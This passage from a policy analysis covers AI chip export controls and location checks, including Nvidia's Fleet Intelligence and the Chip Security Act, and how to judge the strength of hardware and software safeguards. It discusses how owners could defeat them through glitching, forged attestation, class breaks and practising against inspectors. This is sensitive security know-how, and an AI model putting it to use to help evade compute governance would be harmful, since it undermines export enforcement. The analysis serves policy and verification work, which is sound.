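CSET argues that an imperfect check can still be worthwhile because export enforcement does not have to catch every chip. A failed ping gives BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that enforces US export controls, a lead to investigate, and smugglers have to spend money to avoid failing. Feldgoise expects this to deter some smuggling but says nobody can know how much.

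### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

According to Newsroom America, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips' performance across data centres, which could also indicate the country the chips were in. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the tool as combining server readings with communication delays.

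On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neocloud" providers outside the United States, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

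The announcement gave no start date and did not specify which chips the requirement covers. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said what will happen to providers that refuse. Nvidia's most obvious sanction would be to stop selling to them, which would matter to a growing cloud company but not to a shell company that has already resold its chips.

Voltgrid News also reports, again at second hand, that the signed reports Fleet Intelligence relies on are available only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. If so, the tool is a firmware-bound safeguard on those chips and a software-only one on the H100, where a provider's administrator could presumably alter its reports. The H100 can sign attestation reports, and Transformer mentions a successful demonstration of ping-based checks on it using Google cloud servers, so the limit does not seem to come from the chip's hardware.

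### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The US government may soon make location checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip export bills that includes the Act on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The House's final version of the annual defence bill also includes the Act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). As of 9 December, Congress was on course to pass the defence bill within days, but it was not yet law.

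The main provisions of the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which negotiators may since have changed, are quoted by Rehman:

| Deadline | Provision |
|---|---|
| One year after enactment | Exported AI chips must have a mechanism that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted them |
| One year after enactment | A rule must require reports to BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including when there is evidence of tampering |
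| Two years after enactment | The Commerce Department must finish assessing stronger mechanisms |
| Up to two years after that assessment | The department may require the stronger mechanisms |

The first provision allows mechanisms at any layer, but it calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect. In practice, that favours audits, software and the keys already in chips over new silicon. If the law took effect in December 2026 with these deadlines, stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030.

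The reporting rule would deal with owners who make a chip hard to locate. If a chip stopped responding, the company would have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before it had to report the chip. It would also have to report attempts to disable or spoof the check.

Rehman objects that the committee's version allows "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Audits are the only method that can catch a copied key, but an owner who knows the date could defeat them by bringing chips back for the visit or borrowing others to fill the racks.

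### Objections and replies

The chip industry has mainly objected that the requirements are unproven. Transformer reports that in July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade bodies called the tracking rules "burdensome" and asked Congress for a full feasibility review first. The association repeated its doubts in March 2026.

According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia's representatives responded to the technical questions in conversation with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable, since the company is now imposing a location check on some of its customers.

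James Petrie also told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, its processors already contain the key that a location check needs. None of this shows whether the check would withstand an owner who attacks the key. In this debate, "feasible" mostly means that Nvidia could build and deploy a check, which is a much lower standard than resisting such an attack.

Hoefer (2025) also argues, in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, that owners could spoof location signals or route them through proxies, that the system would reveal where sensitive computers are, and that honest companies would pay for it while smugglers found ways round it.

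The point about proxies is right for an agent that reports an address, but a proxy cannot shorten the round trip of a signed reply. Hoefer's second criticism depends partly on who holds the data. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, replies that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It adds that isolated data centres could use on-site audits instead of pings.

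The committee's version weakens that reply, because it would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. A single ping reveals only a rough area, but a complete register would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Rehman wants the register made compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. Supporters of the bill therefore have to choose between the strongest privacy argument and the most useful enforcement tool.

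Critics also worry that foreign customers will buy from other suppliers, such as China's Huawei, if American chips come with tracking. Chinese officials' fears of remote shutdown have made this more plausible, even though a ping-based check needs no way to turn a chip off. Transformer considers Huawei still far behind in quality and scale, so customers who switched in 2025 would have lost a lot of performance.

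The burden on honest companies depends on the layer. For a cloud provider with new chips and a good connection, sending a signed reply takes almost no work. Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia's tool is free. An operator of isolated machines would have to admit auditors instead, which costs more and may expose confidential work.

Hoefer's objection about who uses the chip is harder to answer. A chip in Singapore would have the same location whether it served an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, so better timing or a stronger key would not help. The Commerce Department's new rules on remote access address this separately and rely on cloud providers knowing their customers.

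A location check also does not stop a smuggled chip from working. Once the chip is in China, its new owner can disconnect it from the internet so that it answers no pings, and the regulator learns only that it is missing. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips.

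## How comparisons between layers are made credible

CSET's finding that pings work better than physical inspections may not hold if owners have copied their chips' keys. Most claims that one safeguard is stronger than another depend on conditions like this, often unstated. A regulator deciding whether to accept a firmware check now or wait years for one in silicon needs to know how much stronger the silicon check would be, against which attackers, and on what evidence.

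### What a comparison has to hold fixed

An analyst comparing two safeguards has to keep five things the same: the function, the attacker, the attacker's access, the number of chips and the time allowed. The common claim that hardware is more secure than software leaves all five unspecified.

Comparisons between layers can easily overlook that the safeguards do different jobs. By the earlier estimates, glitching the licence check on 10,000 chips might cost $1.5 million, and forging their attestation reports $156,000. The two attacks achieve different things, because an owner who has forged every report has hidden what the chips are running but still needs licences to run them. The difference in cost therefore does not show that a licence check in firmware is ten times as strong as a trusted execution environment.

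A difference in access can reverse the usual ranking of hardware above software. The H100 counts its operations in silicon, but the administrator of its host can reset or forge the counters. A cloud customer cannot log in to the provider's billing system, which is ordinary software, and change the records. The billing software therefore constrains a customer better than the hardware counter constrains an owner, though neither would constrain the provider's own administrators.

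It is hard to compare how long two safeguards lasted unless attackers put similar effort into breaking them. Outsiders took about a year to defeat Nvidia's revised mining limiter on most cards, whereas the Xbox One's boot code lasted more than 12 years. The Xbox's better engineering probably explains part of the difference, but miners also had a stronger financial incentive, because they earned money from every card they unlocked, while the Xbox's attackers were mostly hobbyists.

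The analyst also has to find the easiest attack on each safeguard, which for a licence check in silicon may be stealing a signing key.

A fully specified claim might read: "A company that owns 10,000 chips, has root access and can open the servers cannot bypass the licence check on half of the chips within a year for less than $50 million." The figures are invented, but a claim this precise can be tested.

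### Fixed costs and costs per chip

The number of chips matters because freeing *n* of them costs *F* + *n* × *c*, where *F* is the development cost and *c* is the cost per chip. One hypothetical attack costs $5 million to develop and $50,000 per chip, perhaps because a technician has to edit each chip's circuits. A second hypothetical attack costs $20 million to develop but only $10 per chip, perhaps because it exploits a flaw in signed firmware.

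| Chips freed | $5 million plus $50,000 each | $20 million plus $10 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.05 million | $20.0 million |
| 300 | $20.0 million | $20.0 million |
| 1,000 | $55.0 million | $20.0 million |
| 10,000 | $505 million | $20.1 million |

The first attack costs about a quarter as much as the second for one chip but 25 times as much for 10,000. The costs are equal at about 300 chips. A regulator worried about large clusters would therefore rank the two safeguards in the wrong order if it relied on a security test of a single chip.

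The second attack is a class break, because almost all of its cost is in *F*. At $30,000 each, 10,000 new chips would cost $300 million. A company that could legally buy them would have no reason to spend $505 million on the first attack, but could save a lot of money with the second.

A class break can also cost later attackers less than the first, as it did for miners who downloaded a program to unlock their Nvidia cards. A published estimate of *F* therefore applies to the first attacker.

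A designer can sometimes force an attacker to break chips one at a time, rather than the whole class at once, by giving each chip its own secret. This works only if the regulator checks for each chip's own secret.

The formula underestimates the cost of attacks that damage chips. Suppose the $10 attack destroys one chip in ten. To end up with 10,000 working chips, the owner has to attack about 11,100 and lose about 1,100, worth $33 million. This raises the total from $20.1 million to about $53 million. The formula also underestimates the cost of attacks that need repeating, such as a glitch at every restart.

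### When cheating does not pay

Some attackers could afford to cheat but fear discovery, so cost is only part of their decision. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, mathematically defined security against such attackers for cryptographic protocols in which parties who distrust each other calculate something together without revealing their private data. Earlier protocols assumed either that everyone would follow the instructions, which was too trusting, or that someone might cheat whatever the consequences, which made the protocols slow.

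Aumann and Lindell describe a protocol by its deterrence factor, the minimum chance that the honest parties will notice an attempt to cheat. In one of their protocols, the first party prepares several scrambled copies of a calculation. The second party picks one at random, opens the others to check them, and then uses the one it picked. With three copies, and each bit of private data split into three pieces, the deterrence factor is 50%. With ten copies and ten pieces, it is about 90%.

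Inspecting a random sample of chips works on the same principle. Suppose cheating would bring an owner a gain *G*, the chance of detection is *d*, and the penalty is *P*. If a caught cheater keeps the gain, cheating does not pay when

*d* × *P* > *G*.

Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, give the condition for a cheater who gains nothing if caught. In the same symbols, cheating does not pay when

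*d* > *G* / (*G* + *P*).

If the gain from cheating is $100 million and the penalty is $300 million, inspectors need a detection rate above 33% to deter cheaters who keep the gain when caught, and above 25% to deter those who lose it. Aumann and Lindell compare the first case to a bank robber who may keep the money after being caught. AI developers would often be in that position, because a company that has already trained a forbidden model still has the model when inspectors find the altered chips. An agreement that required the company to delete the model, and included a way to verify the deletion, would deter more cheating with the same number of inspections.

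The penalty also depends on who learns of the cheating. Asharov and Orlandi point out that a party who detects cheating may be unable to prove it to anyone else, so the cheater's reputation suffers only with the victim. Their protocol therefore produces a certificate that outsiders can check. It has to meet several conditions that would also apply to chip inspections:

- Nobody can forge evidence against an innocent party.
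- Publishing the evidence does not reveal the honest party's secrets.
- A cheater cannot avoid detection by stopping as soon as the check turns out to be one it will fail.

The last condition matters if an owner can refuse access after learning which chips the inspectors have chosen. The agreement would have to treat such a refusal as a failed inspection. The owner would also have to declare all of its chips before the inspectors choose, and be unable to swap any afterwards. The first condition is difficult to meet if the inspectors work for a rival state, since the owner can accuse them of damaging the chip. A neutral laboratory could examine the chip, provided both sides had watched the chip all the way there.

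### How many chips to inspect

If a fraction *a* of the chips are altered and inspectors recognise an altered chip with probability *r*, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* is about

*d* = 1 − (1 − *a* × *r*)^*n*.

Suppose an owner has altered 1% of 10,000 chips and inspectors examine 300. With perfect inspection, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, the chance falls to 78%, and they would have to examine 600 to return to 95%.

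The size of the sample matters much more than the size of the fleet. Three hundred inspections would also give a 95% chance of detection in a fleet of a million chips with 1% altered. But they would detect cheating only about 26% of the time if the owner had altered ten chips in 10,000. Regulators can tolerate this if ten chips are too few to do much harm.

Taking chips apart makes sampling expensive. Dismantling 300 chips worth $30,000 each would destroy $9 million of equipment, or 3% of the fleet. Checking seals on 300 enclosures would cost far less, but inspectors would probably miss more of the altered chips.

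The 78% figure assumes that inspectors have a separate 50% chance of detecting each altered chip. That is unlikely if the owner altered them all in the same way. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the inspectors' method can reveal this kind of alteration at all. They then have a 95% chance of success if the method works and none if it doesn't, which gives about 48% overall. Examining more chips would hardly raise that figure, so adding a different method of inspection would help more.

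### Attackers who practise

An owner can buy spare chips and enclosures, open them in private and have its own experts inspect the results. It can then choose a method of attack that its experts cannot detect. This practice raises the fixed cost of an attack because it uses up equipment and time, but it may greatly reduce the chance of being caught.

Recognition rates from ordinary tests are too optimistic. If inspectors catch half of the alterations that a test team tries, a cheating owner will choose from the other half. If the recognition rate for the chosen method is only 1%, inspecting 300 chips would reveal the cheating about 3% of the time.

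Inspectors can make an owner's practice less useful by keeping some of their methods secret or changing them between visits. They can also keep detailed images and re-examine them years later with better techniques, so the owner would have to hide the alteration from techniques that do not yet exist. These measures work best against owners who expect to still care about detection later.

### False alarms

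An inspection can also wrongly flag an intact chip as altered. Suppose this happens with 1% of intact chips. Inspectors who examine 300 of an honest owner's chips would then have a 95% chance of raising at least one false alarm. They would have the same chance of catching an owner who had altered 1% of the chips, so an alarm by itself would barely help them tell who is cheating.

Keeping the chance of accusing an honest owner below 5% would require a false-alarm rate of no more than about one in 5,900 chips, which few inspection methods are likely to achieve. It is more practical to re-examine every suspicious chip by a second method. If that method also has a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent of the first's, only one intact chip in 10,000 would fail both, and an honest owner would face about a 3% chance of a false accusation. The second method will also clear some altered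 chips, so inspectors need a larger sample.

Published accuracy figures often hide this trade-off. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) describes circuits that monitor an AI chip's calculations for signs that someone has flipped bits in the model's parameters. Detection accuracy was up to 98% for models that process images and between 74% and 95% for language models. A single accuracy figure combines missed attacks with false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged 2% of intact chips each day, an owner of 10,000 intact chips would have to investigate about 200 false alarms a day.

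Rahaman and colleagues designed these circuits to protect a model, so the results do not measure how well a governance safeguard would resist its owner. They used design software for a 28-nanometre process to estimate the hardware overhead, including less than 4% extra chip area. The figures for a manufactured chip could differ.

### What certificates show

A regulator might prefer an official certificate to its own estimates. Under FIPS 140-3, the current US standard for cryptographic devices, Level 1 requires no special physical protection. Level 2 requires tampering to leave visible traces, and Level 3 requires a stronger enclosure that erases secrets when someone opens a cover. Level 4 adds an envelope that detects tampering from any direction.

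Nvidia's H100 has a FIPS Level 2 certificate, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia obtain it. The certificate is evidence that an independent laboratory has tested the chip's cryptographic functions. But Level 2 does not require a chip to resist an owner with laboratory equipment, and the standard does not cover whether someone could remove a licence check.

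Devices built specifically to store keys can reach a higher security level. One received a FIPS 140-3 Level 3 certificate in August 2026, according to Intelligence Community News' *Thales TCT's post quantum HSM achieves FIPS 140 3 Level 3*. Nvidia's newer module, Vera PSC, was still under review for a FIPS 140-3 certificate on 6 November 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026).

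NIST (2025) describes the four levels as qualitative, so they do not correspond to amounts of money or effort. It adds that the certificates involve no reliability test and carry no warranty. A certificate covers only the product version that the laboratory tested. If a vendor repairs a flaw in its firmware, the regulator may have to choose between accepting the uncertified repair and keeping the certified version with its known flaw.

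Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, comes closer to measuring an attacker's effort. Evaluators try to break the product and score each attack for attack potential, which rises with the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. For smartcards, they score the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of repeating it on another card. This separation closely matches the distinction between *F* and *c*, and would suit AI chips well.

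The scheme's best-known label, the evaluation assurance level (EAL), mainly describes how thoroughly evaluators examined the product. sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (2026) lists an EAL4+ certificate that covers Nvidia software used in vehicles but no data-centre chip. The plus sign refers to an added requirement for how the company handles reported flaws, not to greater resistance to attack.

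### Proofs, attacks and open designs

A formal proof is a mathematical argument that a design meets its specification. It could establish that a licence circuit never accepts the same licence twice, whatever sequence of messages it receives. Testing could not establish this, because testers cannot try every sequence. But the proof holds only if the transistors behave as the model describes, so it does not cover voltage glitches. It also cannot show that the specification omitted something important.

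RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes using formal methods for the most critical components of a data centre designed to protect AI models from theft by states, including the protocols that pass data between its separate areas. The design has not been tested.

Independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to defeat a safeguard, gives the most direct evidence of its strength. It can find attacks that the designers did not imagine, and a successful attack sets an upper limit on the cost of defeating the safeguard. TEE.fail showed that an owner could forge attestation reports with less than $1,000 of equipment, so it is no longer credible to claim that attacking the affected systems requires a million-dollar laboratory.

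A failed attack is much harder to interpret. A better-equipped team might have succeeded, so the test report should give the team's budget, time, skills, access and number of spare devices. Small tests also give uncertain results. If attackers tampered once with each of the 16 AI chips in Lucid Computing's planned test and inspectors noticed every attempt, the true detection rate could still be as low as 83%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show a rate of at least 99%, inspectors would have to catch 299 attempts in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of tampering the team tried.

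A bounty offers money to anyone who reports a working attack. If a well-publicised $1 million bounty goes unclaimed for years, finding an attack is probably difficult for the researchers it attracts. But a company with 10,000 locked chips worth $300 million would have little reason to sell a working attack for $1 million. A bounty also measures mainly how hard it is to find an attack, unless its rules require participants to repeat the attack on many devices.

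Open designs and destructive sampling are useful mainly in combination, and even together they cannot prove that a chip has not been tampered with. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI developers from the most capable states, calls for X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical tests of critical hardware. It also calls for developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, for example to confirm that they reject unsigned code. Such tests would catch a missing or faulty feature, but a chip that normally rejects unsigned code may still accept it during a glitch.

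| Evidence | What it can show | Use on AI chips or governance prototypes so far |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 | A tested version meets a list of requirements | Nvidia's H100, at Level 2 |
| Common Criteria | Evaluators' attacks needed at least a given level of effort | Nvidia's vehicle software, but no data-centre chip in the examples above |
| Formal proof | A design meets its specification | Proposed for parts of a secure data centre |
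| Red-teaming | A particular attack works, at a known cost | Academic attacks on commercial products; Lucid's test is planned |
| Bounty | Finding an attack is hard for those who tried | Petrie recommends bounties for licensing firmware |
| Open design | Outsiders can examine the plans | Security components such as OpenTitan and Caliptra |
| Destructive sampling | Sampled chips match the plans, within the limits of the microscope | Experiments on older and simpler chips |

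The two main hardware proposals, flexHEG and the embedded off-switch, have the least evidence of this kind. Nobody had tested either against physical attacks when Ansari reviewed them in April 2026. O'Gara and colleagues, who include several hardware-security researchers, also list stronger protection against tampering among the unsolved research problems.

### Experiment and judgement in existing comparisons

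Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close each is to deployment, which is easy to mistake for a ranking by strength. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or production systems exist, "near-term" that engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research, "requires R&D" that it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" that there is no clear way to build it. Checks on cloud accounts receive the highest rating even though a provider's staff can switch them off.

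Ansari based the ratings on personal judgement of published work, without a formal survey of experts. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Secret or commercial research may be ahead of what has been published.

Some of the underlying evidence has already changed. Ansari wrote that confidential computing did not yet support several AI chips working together, but other researchers have since measured its speed on eight chips.

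Ansari's three tiers of attacker also rest mostly on judgement, and published attacks contradict one of the boundaries between them. Ansari reserves glitching for groups with more money than ordinary commercial actors, but a company trying to save millions of dollars in licence fees could afford the $50 board that was used to glitch AMD's processors. The claim that states cannot edit thousands of chips one by one is more plausible, but nobody has published a measured cost per chip.

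RAND's five security levels are based on opinions collected more systematically. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists, security staff at AI companies and people who study insider threats. They listed 38 ways to steal an AI model's parameters and scored how feasible each was for attackers at each level, from 1 to 5. The list is well grounded in fact, because most of the methods have appeared in real attacks.

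The scores are less certain. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave no numbers, so RAND calls each score a "center of mass" of opinion. The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks and less capable attackers. They disagreed much more about state attackers, physical access, supply chains and attacks that measure a device's emissions, the subjects that matter most for chips.

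The scores estimate whether one operation could make progress towards stealing a model from an average technology company with basic security, taking into account whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. A chip regulator therefore cannot take a score of 2 for physical attacks on hardware to mean that an owner would have trouble removing a safeguard from its own chips.

Later work has built on the levels without adding much experimental evidence. RAND extended them to the protection of research ideas, using expert discussions, a review of published work and an analysis of gaps in existing security. Thiergart and colleagues turned the highest level into detailed requirements with help from about 100 technical specialists, and listed their remaining disagreements. Both give a buyer a sensible list of precautions, but neither shows that a site following it would keep out a state.

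| Claim | Basis | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Owners can defeat a mining limit that relies on a driver | Public attacks on Nvidia's limiter | Gaming cards only |
| Cheap equipment can glitch a boot check | Experiments on three generations of AMD processors | No AI chips among them |
| An owner can forge attestation reports | Experiments on Intel and AMD servers | No keys extracted from AI chips |
| Pings find more diverted chips per dollar than inspections | CSET's simulation | Owners who copy keys |
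| Thousands of security blocks are harder to defeat than one | Calculation with assumed success rates | No manufactured chip |
| States cannot afford to edit thousands of chips | Ansari's judgement | No measured cost per chip |
| Only the most capable states can carry out certain attacks | RAND's expert scores | Wide disagreement about states |

The experiments mostly show that existing safeguards fail, while claims that future ones will succeed rest on calculation and judgement, partly because researchers can attack only safeguards that exist. Silicon safeguards are not necessarily strong just because nobody has broken them, or weak just because commercial products with other purposes have failed.

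### Is evidence of tampering enough?

Ansari argues that against companies and private groups, a safeguard is strong enough if breaking it costs more than obeying the rules. For states, the proposed standard is tamper evidence. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It combines material records with site visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images, so a state that cheats has to get past every check.

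The sampling arithmetic supports this argument, especially because a cheating state has to avoid detection at every inspection. If each annual inspection independently had a 78% chance of detecting the cheating, the state's chance of escaping three in a row would be about 1%.

However, the inspectors must be able to see the traces. Ansari suggests cutting open chips to examine their cross-sections, but also cites an AI audit framework that places destructive hardware tests at its highest level of assurance. The framework's creators consider that level not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Site visits are possible today, but they do not reveal a few altered wires inside a chip.

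Inspectors also have to find the tampering in time. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about 12 days. Annual inspections might not find the altered chips until many months later, when the state already had the model and could have copied it. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with material that a state could quickly turn into a weapon. They may be able to recover that material, but nobody can be sure of finding every copy of a model.

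Ansari acknowledges other differences. Unlike nuclear material, AI chips do not give off radiation that border guards can detect. The IAEA also works with the consent of the states it inspects, cannot shut down their facilities, and took decades to develop.

The argument fails when a state no longer minds being caught. If a cheater keeps what it gained, even certain detection deters it only when the penalty is greater than the gain. A government that expected advanced AI to decide a war might think no likely penalty was large enough, and one already under heavy sanctions might have little left to lose. Aumann and Lindell themselves warn against assuming that covert adversaries will avoid being caught no matter what they must give up to do so.

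North Korea, for example, expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month, and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The expulsion gave other governments a clear warning almost four years before the test, but the warning did not prevent it.

A state that openly left an AI agreement could give much less warning. With 10,000 working chips, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about four months, or sooner with more chips. Evidence of tampering would still be useful if other states could respond within that time, for example by stopping further chip sales. If they could not, the safeguard itself would have to disable the chips, and its strength would be measured by how much it would cost the state to keep them running.
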